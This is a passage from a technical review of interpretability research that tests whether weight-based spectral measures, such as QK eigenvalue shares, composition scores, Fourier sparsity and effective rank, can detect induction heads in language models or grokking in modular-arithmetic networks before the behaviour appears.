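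Olsson and colleagues chose a behavioural definition of induction heads because they could not reverse-engineer these heads in models with MLP blocks. An MLP block is not linear, so analysts cannot multiply its weights into the matching term. Even without MLPs, the number of routes grows quickly with depth. With 12 heads per layer, a token's information can reach a second-layer head directly or through any of 12 earlier heads. That gives 13 routes to the query and 13 to the key, or 169 combinations, of which the trace covers 12. For a head in the third layer there are 28,561 combinations. The trace would also miss a different induction mechanism that matches positions instead of tokens, which Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2.

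### Measuring direction in a QK matrix

Li applied eigenvalues to the QK matrices of much larger models. Li's main measures, which use the split of a QK matrix into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric (or skew-symmetric) part A, are

directional share = ‖A‖ / ‖W_QK‖

rotational share = Σₖ |Im λₖ| / Σₖ |λₖ|

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm and Im λₖ is the imaginary part of an eigenvalue. The directional share contains the same information as the symmetry score in *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025), which found that models that read text in both directions have more symmetric QK matrices than models that generate it from left to right.

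Both measures are well above zero for a random head. Random weights divide equally between S and A in squared size, so the directional share is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The rotational share for random weights in GPT-2 is about 0.61. A rotational share of 0.6 in a trained head is therefore about what random weights would give, and isn't evidence that the head has learned to rotate.

Counting the signs of the symmetric part's eigenvalues reveals even less. Earlier work on GPT-2 had taken a head with 33 negative values among its 64 largest as a possible sign of self-suppression. But O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, inspected 9,512 heads in 14 models and found that exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues were negative in every one. The reason is a short piece of algebra:

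xᵀSx = (W_Q x) · (W_K x) = ¼ ‖W_Q x + W_K x‖² − ¼ ‖W_Q x − W_K x‖²

If its query and key weights are linearly independent, a head with 64 dimensions contributes 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues regardless of what it has learned, so only their sizes can reflect training.

Li compared the measures with behavioural scores for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The table gives the rank correlations. Its last row uses the share of total eigenvalue size that comes from positive eigenvalues of the full QK matrix.

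| Measure | Previous-token score | Duplicate-token score | Induction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional share | +0.47 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
| Positive-eigenvalue share | −0.63 | +0.59 | +0.57 |

Before calculating these correlations, Li predicted that induction heads would be directional, but they turned out to be the opposite. They also look almost the same as duplicate-token heads, which fits the minimal model by Muşat and colleagues, where the two mechanisms can have identical singular values. The eigenvalues of a QK matrix therefore separate heads that match content from heads that attend to the previous token, but they do not distinguish induction heads from other heads that match content.

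An induction head's QK matrix is symmetric only if the previous-token head writes a token's identity into much the same directions that originally held it. Li attributes the symmetry to the induction head only having to match content, since the previous-token head handles the shift in position. This can't be the whole explanation, because the induction head in the two-dimensional example above also only matches content, but its QK matrix has a directional share of 0.71 and no positive eigenvalues.

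One of GPT-2's induction heads, 5.1 (layer 5, head 1), depends on its antisymmetric part. Removing that part raised the loss on an induction task from 0.21 to 1.77. Across all heads, however, removing the symmetric part damaged general predictions 6.7 times as much as removing the antisymmetric part. None of the spectral measures predicted which heads depended on their antisymmetric part.

### Previous-token heads in seven models

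The half of the circuit that handles position has a more distinctive spectrum, but its pattern depends on how the model encodes position. GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and GPT-Neo-1.3B add a learned vector for each position to the residual stream. BLOOM-1b1 uses ALiBi, which lowers the attention score in proportion to the distance between tokens. The two Pythia models and Llama-3-8B use rotary embeddings.

In each model, Li took the five heads with the highest previous-token scores and ranked their rotational share against that of all the model's heads. A percentile of 89 means the share was higher than in 89% of heads.

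| Model | Position encoding | Median percentile of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned vectors | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned vectors | 23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned vectors | 14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 26 |
| Pythia-410M | Rotary | 89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Rotary | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | Rotary | 79 |

The three rotary models all rank above the other four. If position encoding made no difference, this would happen one time in 35 (p = 0.029), the lowest probability that seven models allow. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, since two of the three rotary models come from the same family and only one model uses ALiBi.

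The pattern plausibly comes from how each model encodes position. With learned position vectors, a head can find the previous token by matching the vectors of neighbouring positions, which takes little rotation. Under ALiBi, position doesn't enter the QK matrix. A rotary head has to encode the offset in the rotated dimensions of its queries and keys.

However, the previous-token heads in rotary models rank high mainly because the other heads have changed. The previous-token heads still have a rotational share of about 0.61, the random value, while the median over all heads has fallen to between 0.40 and 0.45. A search for heads that differ from the null spectrum would therefore flag most heads in these models and could miss the previous-token heads.

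The bₜ terms, the part of the weights that carries rotary phase, account for some of the link between rotational share and previous-token behaviour. When Li controlled for them, the association weakened by 61% in Pythia-410M, 38% in Pythia-1.4B and 98% in Llama-3-8B, though a different estimator gave lower figures. Randomly changing which dimensions formed a rotating pair still weakened the association in the Pythia models by about a third. Much of the link in those models may reflect how heavily a head uses the rotated dimensions, regardless of their exact frequencies.

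### Twenty-two checkpoints of Pythia

Li followed these measures through 22 public checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Before downloading any checkpoint, Li fixed a plan to test whether the spectral signature appears before the behaviour and whether it can identify which head will become the previous-token head. The main measure was the phase share, the fraction of the squared weights in a head's rotated dimensions that belongs to the bₜ terms. It is 0.5 for random weights.

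For the first half a billion tokens, previous-token scores stayed at about 0.01, phase shares at 0.500, and composition between the heads that would later form the circuit at its random level.

Both models then formed a previous-token head over the same steps. Its score rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000, while its phase share jumped from the 3rd or 4th percentile of all heads to between the 90th and the 99th. Induction scores, in-context learning and K-composition also rose between 1 and 4 billion tokens.

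The change in the spectrum looks more abrupt than it was, because a percentile only ranks heads against each other. At step 512, most heads still had phase shares so close to 0.5 that a tiny difference could move a head from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The previous-token head's phase share rose only from 0.500 to 0.578 over all of training, and much of that increase came after the behaviour had formed.

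Before the behaviour appeared, nothing in the spectra Li measured reliably distinguished the future previous-token head, even though Li already knew from the final checkpoint which head to look at. At step 512, the behaviour was more than a third of the way to its maximum while the phase share still ranked near the bottom, so the behaviour came first if either did.

The population changed more over the next hundredfold increase in training text, when the median rotational share fell from 0.61 to 0.40 in one model and 0.45 in the other. A sharp difference between previous-token heads and the rest therefore develops mostly in later training, and a detector calibrated on finished models could depend on a difference that does not yet exist when the circuit forms.

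The two models agree closely but are not fully independent, since Pythia models of different sizes saw the same text in the same order.

### Training with parts of the spectrum suppressed

Observations like these cannot show whether the circuit depends on the spectral feature that accompanies it. Li tested this by training two-layer attention-only models with penalties on parts of their QK matrices. Each sequence had its own random rule for which token follows which, so a model could predict well only by looking up what had followed the same token earlier in the sequence. The next token obeyed the rule 90% of the time and was random otherwise.

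One penalty forced the plain QK matrix to be symmetric, and the other suppressed the rotary phase, which exists only in rotary models. Li ran five random seeds for each combination and recorded when induction formed.

| Position encoding | Constraint | Mean steps to formation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors | None | 600 | |
| Learned vectors | Symmetric QK matrix | 1,740 | 2.9 times |
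| Rotary | None | 940 | |
| Rotary | Phase suppressed | about 1,300 | 1.4 times |
| Rotary | Symmetric QK matrix | about 1,560 | 1.7 times |

Every constraint delayed the circuit's formation by a statistically significant amount, but none prevented it or reduced the model's final performance. When the rotary phase was suppressed, a previous-token head still formed with a phase share of only 0.005, and the cosine terms alone made its attention peak one position back. When the QK matrix was symmetric, the rotary models used the phase instead, as described earlier.

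The largest surprise was how much symmetry slowed models with learned position vectors. In these small models, the fast solution was antisymmetric, yet the previous-token heads of GPT-2 and similar models end up looking symmetric. Li attributes this to the large models having about a thousand times more data in which to reach a solution that is hard to find. In a companion note, Li reports that encouraging the symmetric solution during training, without forbidding the antisymmetric one, caused only a 1.3-fold delay.

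These experiments separate three claims about a circuit and a spectral feature:

- Dependence means that a trained circuit stops working without the feature. Removing the rotary phase from one previous-token head raised the induction loss from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia-410M, from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama-3-8B.
- Preference means that training finds a solution with the feature sooner. The delays in the table are evidence of this.
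- Necessity means that the circuit cannot form without the feature. Li found no such feature.

Removing the phase from a fully formed head does severe damage because the rest of the model has adapted to it. A model that never had the phase learns to work without it, so the damage doesn't show that the phase is necessary.

A detector can rely on the signature when training produces it as usual, even if the circuit can also form without it. But the detector would have missed the previous-token heads in the phase-suppressed models, so a missing signature is weak evidence that a circuit is absent, especially in a model with an unusual architecture or training objective. The small models also show only what is possible on a simple task. There are larger language models with symmetric attention, such as Reformer, which shares one set of weights between queries and keys, but according to Li nobody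 has analysed the circuits that form in them.

### Composition between heads during training

The composition score is the weight measure closest to the mechanism itself, because it compares what one head writes with what another reads. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) tracked two related measures in a two-layer transformer, with one head per layer, that learned to continue repeated segments in 64-token sequences. They also tested the model on longer repeats and a different token distribution, where a model that had only learned which tokens were common would fail.

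Their diagonal score takes the product P = W_QK W_OV, with W_QK from the second layer and W_OV from the first:

diagonal score = (mean of diagonal entries − mean of all entries) / standard deviation of all entries

When the entries average close to zero, this is roughly the trace of P divided by its Frobenius norm. It is a normalised version of Olsson's trace that leaves out the token embeddings and needs no data. The subspace score measures the closest alignment between the ten strongest directions that the second head's keys read and the ten strongest that the first head writes. In 1,024 dimensions, two random sets of ten directions would score about 0.18.

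Both scores jumped at the same time as accuracy on the unfamiliar sequences. A one-layer model never learned the task. Two-layer models also failed to learn the copying rule within 20,000 steps if the training data contained fewer than about 740 different repeated segments. These two-layer models would make a good control for testing whether composition rises when induction doesn't form, because they have the same architecture as the models that learned the rule.

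In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that composition between attention heads rose well before induction appeared. They trained a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters and tracked its K-composition. They divided training into stages using the local learning coefficient, a measure of model complexity that requires data.

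| Steps | Change in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three and four tokens, and the future circuit's heads begin to compose |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Previous-token scores keep rising and induction heads form |

The composition score therefore began to rise at least 2,000 steps before the induction heads' prefix-matching scores. This is the best evidence so far that a data-free measure can change before induction heads form. It also fits the prediction by Muşat and colleagues that an induction head's matching weights start to grow before the previous-token head has properly formed.

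Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the circuit are in place before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns, but their measurements support a weaker claim. Attention to the previous token had already increased slightly in some first-layer heads between steps 900 and 6,500, while the model was learning common short sequences. Learning these sequences may itself require one head to read from another, so the early composition could have served a different purpose, with induction building on it later.

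The two future induction heads and two future previous-token heads were also identified only in hindsight. The induction heads' composition with other first-layer heads fell in later stages, so the right pairs became easier to distinguish from the wrong ones as the circuit formed. Someone watching all pairs from the start would have needed to pick out the right ones before then. Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages in runs with other random seeds, but that does not show that the same lead appears in each run.

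### Checkpoint spacing limits what can come first

In Pythia, Li saw composition rise in the same window as induction, with no comparable lead. Part of the disagreement may come from the models, which differ greatly in size and in how they encode position. The Pythia checkpoints may also be too far apart to show a lead.

Pythia has no public checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000. If a head's weights changed at step 600 and its behaviour at step 900, both changes would first appear at step 1,000, even though more than 600 million tokens of training separated them. When the checkpoints do show the weights changing first, the length of the lead is still uncertain. If the weights first differ at step 1,000 and the behaviour at step 2,000, the true lead could be anything from almost zero to nearly 1,500 steps.

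Aoyama and colleagues judged Pythia to be the only available model family with checkpoints early enough for studying induction, because the first OLMo checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens. For their own models, they saved 30 checkpoints within the first billion tokens, starting at 250,000 tokens. Olsson's small models have about 40 snapshots between 1 and 3 billion tokens, while Pythia has two in that range, at steps 512 and 1,000.

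Training a new model with frequent checkpoints solves the spacing problem but cannot show what happened in the original run. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* notes that its Pythia-14M was retrained with a different data order and on different hardware, so it is a separate run.

The order of events also depends on how researchers date a gradual change. A weight measure can appear to change before the behavioural score only because they record when the weight measure first departs from the null spectrum, but wait for the behavioural score to reach half its final value. A fair comparison would apply the same criterion to both, such as the first checkpoint at which each exceeds its own random variation, and repeat the test over several seeds.

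## Reading the Fourier algorithm from weights in modular arithmetic

Small networks that learn modular addition are the easiest case for detecting a mechanism from weights. Researchers know which algorithm the trained network uses and what pattern it leaves in the weights, so they can look for that pattern in earlier checkpoints. A weight measure based on this knowledge can detect a change thousands of steps before a network generalises, but it detects the same change in networks that never generalise.

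### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. They worked out from its weights and activations that the network turns each number into an angle on a circle, adds the two angles, and finds the number at the resulting angle.

With numbers from 0 to 6, one step around the circle is 360/7 = 51.4 degrees. To add 5 and 4, the network would combine 257.1 and 205.7 degrees. The total is 462.9 degrees, the same direction as 102.9 degrees, which is two steps from zero. The answer is therefore 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

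The network represents angles by their sines and cosines, so it adds angles through multiplication:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

In the example, this is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, the cosine of 102.9 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the size of one step. The correct answer, 2, gets a score of 1.00, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, get 0.62. Adding the scores from a second circle with steps twice as large helps to separate them. The correct answer then has a total score of 2.00, and the best wrong answers have 0.40.

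With 113 numbers, a single circle would leave a gap of only 0.0015 between the scores of the best two answers, so the network needs several circles. Of the 56 possible step sizes, or frequencies, the main network used five, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies.

These frequencies are visible in the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each number from 0 to 112. Taking the same coordinate from each vector in order gives 113 values, which a Fourier transform splits into waves. Only six frequencies had noticeable strength in the trained embedding: the five key ones and one that later layers barely used. In the matrix that maps MLP neurons to output scores, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency accounted for all but 0.55% of the norm.

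A Fourier spectrum contains information that singular values lack. If we shuffled the embedding vectors among the 113 numbers, the singular values would stay the same but the Fourier peaks would disappear. Singular values can show that a matrix mainly uses about ten directions, but to recognise those directions as waves we also need the order of the numbers, which we know from the task.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

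Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of all pairs and divided its training into three phases:

- Memorisation (steps 0 to 1,400): the network fits the training pairs but fails on the others.
- Circuit formation (steps 1,400 to 9,400): the Fourier algorithm gradually takes over on the training pairs, while training and test loss barely change.
- Cleanup (steps 9,400 to 14,000): weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution, and the test loss drops suddenly.

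The sudden improvement therefore comes after the circuit has formed. To track the hidden progress, Nanda and colleagues defined two losses, each computed after altering the network's outputs. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when the key frequencies are removed. Memorisation is spread over many frequencies, so removing five hardly affects it, but a network that relies on the Fourier algorithm fails without them.

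The paper also tracks two measures that use only the weights, the sum of squared weights and the Gini coefficient of the Fourier strengths. The Gini coefficient is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 if one frequency dominates.

| Measure | Needs data | Needs to know | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | Yes | The key frequencies | Starts to fall during circuit formation |
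| Excluded loss | Yes | The key frequencies | Rises during circuit formation |
| Gini coefficient | No | The Fourier basis | Rises sharply only during cleanup |
| Sum of squared weights | No | Nothing | Falls during circuit formation, faster during cleanup |

The two measures that best reveal the hidden phase need both data and the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Someone watching a new run could not simply reuse the frequencies from an old one. In the feed-forward networks that Mehendale and Chopra trained from different random seeds, the strongest frequencies hardly overlapped.

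How long before grokking these measures change depends on how we date grokking. Mehendale and Chopra date it to the step at which test accuracy reaches 95%. In 29 transformers, restricted loss was halfway through its fall about 2,000 steps before that point, and excluded loss was halfway through its rise about 1,000 steps before. But we can infer from their figures that test accuracy passed 50% about 1,060 steps before it reached 95%. If we compare halfway points, restricted loss leads test accuracy by roughly 900 steps, and excluded loss does not lead it.

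The sum of squared weights can be computed without knowing the algorithm, but a fall in it is not a reliable sign of grokking. Mehendale and Chopra's feed-forward networks grok even without weight decay, and in their main runs the weights were still growing long after test accuracy had reached 100%. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that none of their measures can predict when the transition will happen.

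### The Fourier inverse participation ratio

The Gini coefficient describes a whole matrix. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, instead measured each neuron of a feed-forward network with one hidden layer. Let ŵ(f) be the Fourier transform of a neuron's weights across the p possible input numbers. The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is

q_f = |ŵ(f)|² / Σ_g |ŵ(g)|²

IPR = Σ_f q_f²

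This is one divided by the participation ratio defined earlier, with frequencies in place of singular directions. It ranges from 1/p, if all frequencies are equally strong, to 1. A pure cosine wave scores ½ because the transform splits it equally between f and p − f. Random weights score about 0.02 when p is 97.

Doshi and colleagues showed that the IPR can separate neurons by function. They mislabelled 35% of the training examples, and a network without regularisation memorised these while generalising almost perfectly. Its neurons fell into a high-IPR group and a low-IPR group. Removing neurons in order of increasing IPR reduced accuracy on the mislabelled examples but left test accuracy high. Removing them in the opposite order reduced test accuracy instead.

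Measuring neurons individually can reveal structure that a measure of the whole matrix would miss. In Mehendale and Chopra's feed-forward networks, each neuron tends towards one frequency, but that frequency varies between neurons. It takes about 45 of the 48 available frequencies to account for 99% of the first layer's Fourier power. A Gini coefficient for the whole layer, which works well for the transformer by Nanda and colleagues, would therefore show little sparsity.

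### Alarms in networks that never grok

Doshi and colleagues found that the average IPR rises steadily during training. In October 2026, Mehendale and Chopra tested whether this rise could warn of grokking. Their detector fired when the IPR rose more than three standard deviations above its mean in an initial baseline window.

They ran it on 15 feed-forward networks and 14 transformers that grokked. The negative controls were five feed-forward networks trained on randomly permuted labels and seven transformers that memorised their training data but did not generalise within 25,000 steps.

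| Network | Baseline window (steps) | Median lead over grokking (steps) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 2,500 | 10,000 | 5 of 5 |
| Feed-forward | 5,000 | 7,500 | 5 of 5 |
| Feed-forward | 10,000 | 2,500 | 5 of 5 |
| Transformer | 2,500 | 7,625 | 7 of 7 |
| Transformer | 5,000 | 5,250 | 7 of 7 |
| Transformer | 10,000 | 1,000 | 7 of 7 |

The detector nearly always fired before grokking, but it also fired in every control. The length of the baseline window mostly determined how early it fired relative to grokking. In the feed-forward networks, the detector fired almost as soon as the baseline ended, so a window 2,500 steps longer shortened the lead by 2,500 steps. In the transformers, extending the window from 2,500 to 5,000 steps cut the median lead by 2,375 steps. The IPR was rising slowly all along, and the detector picked up the rise once the baseline ended.

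This slow rise may also explain why the IPR seems to change so much earlier than the Gini coefficient, even though both measure Fourier sparsity. The detector responds to the first small departure from the baseline, whereas Nanda and colleagues describe the steepest part of the Gini curve.

In the feed-forward networks, examining the weights in the right basis gave an earlier signal than effective rank did, but the signal also appeared in networks that would not generalise.

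The transformer controls are less conclusive than the others. Six of the seven had weaker weight decay, which slows grokking, and some reached a test accuracy of 9% to 13% by the end, compared with about 1% for guessing. They might have grokked with more training, in which case the alarms were early rather than false. This explanation cannot apply to the feed-forward controls, because their permuted labels follow no rule that a network could discover.

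### Fourier structure without generalisation

A network's weights can contain much of the Fourier algorithm even when the network gets almost every test answer wrong. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained feed-forward networks on addition modulo 97 with up to 30% of the labels wrong. At 30%, the network got 0.23% of the test pairs right. Swaroop took each neuron's strongest frequency and the phases of its input and output waves, and built a new network from clean waves with these values. The new network got 95.5% right.

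Swaroop did the same with a network trained on correct labels, when it had memorised 99% of its training data. The original network got less than 0.01% of the test pairs right, and the rebuilt version got 81% right. The neurons' phases already had approximately the relationship that addition requires, but the waves were too distorted for the network to generalise. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar account, in which a network trained on incomplete data first learns a perturbed version of the Fourier solution that overfits.

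This would explain a rising IPR in transformers that memorise correct examples. It does not explain the alarms with permuted labels, since even Swaroop's noisiest data had 70% correct labels. The 95.5% also partly reflects human input, because Swaroop took the frequencies and phases from the weights but supplied the shape of the waves and knew that these values were worth extracting.

### Circuit synchronisation

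A measure by Sivasankar (2026), in *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, appeared to give about 1,700 steps of warning. It tracks how many neurons share the same strongest frequency, but it uses activations, not weights:

1. Run the network on all p² pairs and group the pairs by their correct sum.
2. Average each neuron's activation within each group.
3. Find the strongest frequency in each neuron's averages.
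4. Calculate the share of neurons that have the most common strongest frequency, rescaled so that chance is 0 and full agreement is 1.

Computing the measure therefore requires the correct answer to every pair, including those held out of training. In nine runs on modular addition, the measure reached a chosen threshold of 0.80 an average of 1,722 steps before validation accuracy reached 95%, with leads ranging from 500 to 3,000 steps. Its final level in the main run was about 0.97. Checkpoints were 500 steps apart, so the shortest leads were only one checkpoint long.

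The closest thing to a negative control was a network without attention, which did not grok within 15,000 steps, yet its score passed the threshold at step 500. The significance test could not have caught this kind of problem, because it shuffled the strongest frequencies among the neurons, which leaves the share of neurons with each frequency unchanged.

Sivasankar has since published a revised version, *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, which replaces this test with a comparison to 200 untrained networks. It withdraws the claims that synchronisation causes grokking and is its earliest predictor, and it no longer relies on any of the modular-addition results, including the 1,700-step lead. It also reports that memorisation precedes synchronisation and that synchronisation is a poor predictor of when grokking occurs. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*,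 still cites the original figure as an example of a measure that changes before grokking.

### Choosing the right basis

The revised paper provides direct evidence of how much the choice of basis matters. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition if we replace each nonzero number with its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵. This equals 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7.

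Sivasankar analyzed the same activations twice, once with the answers in discrete-logarithm order and once in ordinary numerical order. A signal counted as detected when it rose 0.20 above the 95th percentile for untrained networks and stayed there for 500 steps. In 57 of 60 networks, the discrete-logarithm order revealed the same structure earlier than the numerical order did.

However, the mathematically natural basis does not always give the earlier signal. On a task based on the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon, it did so in 7 runs and gave the later signal in 11.

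Weight-based measures also have to match the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that the number of dominant frequencies in the weights was a good indicator for addition. For multiplication, a better indicator was whether the waves were mostly sines or mostly cosines.

For most mechanisms in a language model, nobody knows which basis would play the role that the Fourier basis plays in modular arithmetic. Induction heads are an exception, because we know from their circuit which product of matrices should match a token with itself. Numbers are another, because periodic patterns are a natural thing to look for in their embeddings. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found Fourier peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined, from transformers to older word embeddings. The same peaks appear in a count of how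 often each number occurs in text, and only some of the systems cleanly encoded the remainders that modular arithmetic requires. Even in a sensible basis, then, a Fourier peak may reflect how people write numbers rather than a mechanism for calculating with them.

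## Whether falling rank leads or follows grokking

Unlike Fourier measures, effective rank is useful even to someone who doesn't know which algorithm to look for. Grokking is a good setting for testing it because researchers can train dozens of small networks, record the step at which each one generalises, and compare them with networks that never do. In these tests, rank falls much further in networks that grok, but the fall that distinguishes them rarely begins before test accuracy starts to rise.

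### The claim that rank and validation loss fall together

*Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (Yunis, Patel and colleagues, 2024) described how weight matrices generally tend to lose rank during training. Its main claim about grokking is that the loss on held-out data drops just as low-rank solutions appear in all of a network's weight matrices at once. Yunis (2026) reprints this claim in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*.

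The evidence came from a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition and a 12-layer feed-forward network that learned to classify handwritten digits. Without enough weight decay, neither grokking nor low rank appeared. When training used 90% of the data, generalisation no longer required weight decay, but it still coincided with a fall in rank.

The measure in these plots makes gradual changes hard to see. It is the spectral entropy divided by the matrix's ordinary rank, without the exponential in Roy and Vetterli's definition of effective rank. If the effective rank halves from 100 to 50, the entropy falls only from 4.6 to 3.9, or 15%. A slow early decline could therefore go unnoticed next to a later collapse.

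Yunis and colleagues also saw rank fall in nearly all the weight matrices of larger networks trained in the ordinary way on image, speech and language tasks. Falling rank alone is therefore not a sign of grokking.

### Dating the fall in 29 transformers

Mehendale and Chopra separated grokking from memorisation in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 97. All 29 networks that grokked had memorised their training data by step 250, but the onset of grokking, when test accuracy reached 95%, ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000.

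The study mainly tracked the effective rank of the MLP block's input weights. In every network, this rank first fell to about 60% of its initial value, so the timing analysis starts at step 4,000 to exclude this early fall. A second, sharper fall was steepest about 900 steps after the onset of grokking, however late that onset came, and the timings of the two correlated at 0.99. If memorisation had triggered the second fall, the fall would have come at about the same step in every network. Mehendale and Chopra trained 15 of the 29 networks only after settling on this measure, and the average delay in those 15 was 850 steps.

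From step 4,000 to the end of training, effective rank fell by about 60% in the networks that grokked and by 15% to 23% in seven controls that memorised without grokking. It fell by 15% in the one control with the same weight decay as the grokking networks. The other six had weaker weight decay, and their random initial weights were still shrinking after step 4,000, which probably explains part of their fall in rank.

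Rank falls fastest after the onset but starts falling before it. Mehendale and Chopra date the start to the point where rank begins to drop at a fifth of its peak rate, which was on average 1,888 steps before the onset. By then, average test accuracy was already 34%, and it had passed 10% in 28 of the 29 networks. Someone watching only the weights would have noticed the transition later than someone watching test accuracy.

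Before the transition, the spectra did not show which networks would grok. At step 5,000, when none had generalised, it took an average of 73.5 singular directions to account for 99% of the sum of squares of the MLP input weights in the 29 networks that later grokked, and 75 in the one network with the same weight decay that never did.

Mehendale and Chopra's detector did no better on the concentration of these weights' singular values than it had on Fourier structure. With a 2,500-step baseline window, it fired in all 14 grokking networks, a median of 3,125 steps before the onset, but it also fired in all seven networks that never grokked. These alarms could have occurred because the initial weights were still shrinking. With a 10,000-step window, the detector still fired in three of the seven networks that never grokked, and the median lead fell to 750 steps.

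In the feed-forward networks, effective rank stayed near its maximum until well after the onset. It fell by only 10% in total, compared with 1% in networks trained on random labels.

### Forcing low rank from the start

If low rank caused grokking, a network with low-rank weights from the start should grok sooner. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by writing a weight matrix as a product, W = AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, so the rank of W cannot exceed r.

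This changes the training process as well as the rank. Training adjusts A and B instead of W, and weight decay shrinks A and B. For a given product, the smallest possible penalty on the factors is

‖A‖² + ‖B‖² = 2 Σₖ σₖ

where σₖ are the singular values of AB. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of their squares instead. Singular values of 1 and 1 have the same sum of squares as 1.41 and 0, but their sum is 2 instead of 1.41. Weight decay on the factors therefore favours the more concentrated matrix, even without a cap.

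A fair test needs a factorised control, in which W is also a product but r is large enough to allow full rank. The table gives the mean step at which networks grokked. If some networks failed to grok, the number that did is in brackets.

| Form of the weight matrix | Feed-forward network, first layer | Transformer, MLP input weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix | 12,483 | 10,500 |
| Product, full rank (control) | 1,667 | 14,100 |
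| Product, rank at most 64 | 2,450 | not tested |
| Product, rank at most 32 | 4,133 | 14,350 |
| Product, rank at most 16 | never (0 of 3) | 16,417 (3 of 5) |
| Product, rank at most 8 | never (0 of 3) | 12,500 (1 of 5) |

In the feed-forward network, capping the rank at 32 more than doubles the time to grok compared with a full-rank product. The capped network still groks three times as fast as one with an ordinary matrix, but that speed-up comes from the factorisation. In the transformer, the same cap explains little of the nearly 4,000-step delay in grokking, because almost all of that delay also appears in the control.

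Capping rank did not help networks grok, even when the cap left room for the final solution. The finished transformers needed only about 13 directions in their MLP input weights and 8 in their embeddings, but capping the embedding at 32, 24, 16 or 8 directions stopped 15 of 20 networks from grokking. All five controls grokked.

These experiments rule out a large speed-up from low rank, but not a small one, because each transformer setting had only five networks and their onsets varied by thousands of steps. Capping rank from the start might also block a route that training normally takes through higher-rank weights, so these experiments cannot show that a natural fall in rank plays no part in grokking. Better evidence comes from five feed-forward networks with stronger weight decay, which all grokked although the effective rank of their first layer fell by only 0.5% from its peak.

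### How many directions the network needs

A weight matrix can contain many singular directions that barely affect what the network does. To count the ones that matter, Mehendale and Chopra kept the k strongest directions of a matrix, deleted the rest, and found the smallest k that preserved the network's behaviour. One version of the count requires 99% of the original test accuracy. The other requires the outputs themselves to stay close to the originals:

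‖fₖ − f‖ ≤ 0.1 ‖f‖

where f contains the network's outputs on all test inputs, and fₖ the outputs after the deletion.

The count based on accuracy can fall even if the network still uses just as many directions, because accuracy depends only on which output is largest. Suppose a deletion changes each output by at most 0.1. If the correct output exceeds the next largest by 0.05, the prediction may change, but if the gap is 0.5, the prediction cannot change.

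This happened in the feed-forward networks. Between steps 12,500 and 20,000, the typical lead of the correct output grew from 0.11 to 0.47, and the count based on accuracy fell from 110 directions to 65. The count based on outputs was about 122 both before the onset and at step 20,000. It could hardly have fallen, because these networks learned to output 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others, which requires every available frequency. Leaving out a single frequency changes the outputs by 14%, which exceeds the 10% limit.

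In the transformers, the number of directions each matrix needed to keep the outputs within 10% did fall, from between 27 and 53 at 3,000 steps before the onset to between 11 and 17 at the onset. Mehendale and Chopra call this subspace crystallisation. For three of the four matrices they tested, the count had completed half of its fall 740 to 960 steps before the onset, when test accuracy was already about 60%. Computing the count requires running the network on test inputs, so it can't be done from the weights alone.

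For the MLP input weights, this halfway point came about 1,770 steps before the steepest fall in effective rank, so the networks seem to have stopped using the surplus directions before they disappeared from the weights. Weight decay would produce such a delay. It shrank these weights by 0.1% per step, so a direction that the gradient no longer maintains would take 693 steps to halve and about 2,300 to shrink to a tenth.

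### Rank at the moment of grokking is not final

Yunis and colleagues compared when loss dropped with when low rank began, and Mehendale and Chopra identified when rank fell fastest. In a July 2026 audit, Truong measured when rank stopped falling. Truong mainly used feed-forward networks that learned addition and multiplication modulo 59, and tracked the effective rank of their embeddings, calculated from squared singular values.

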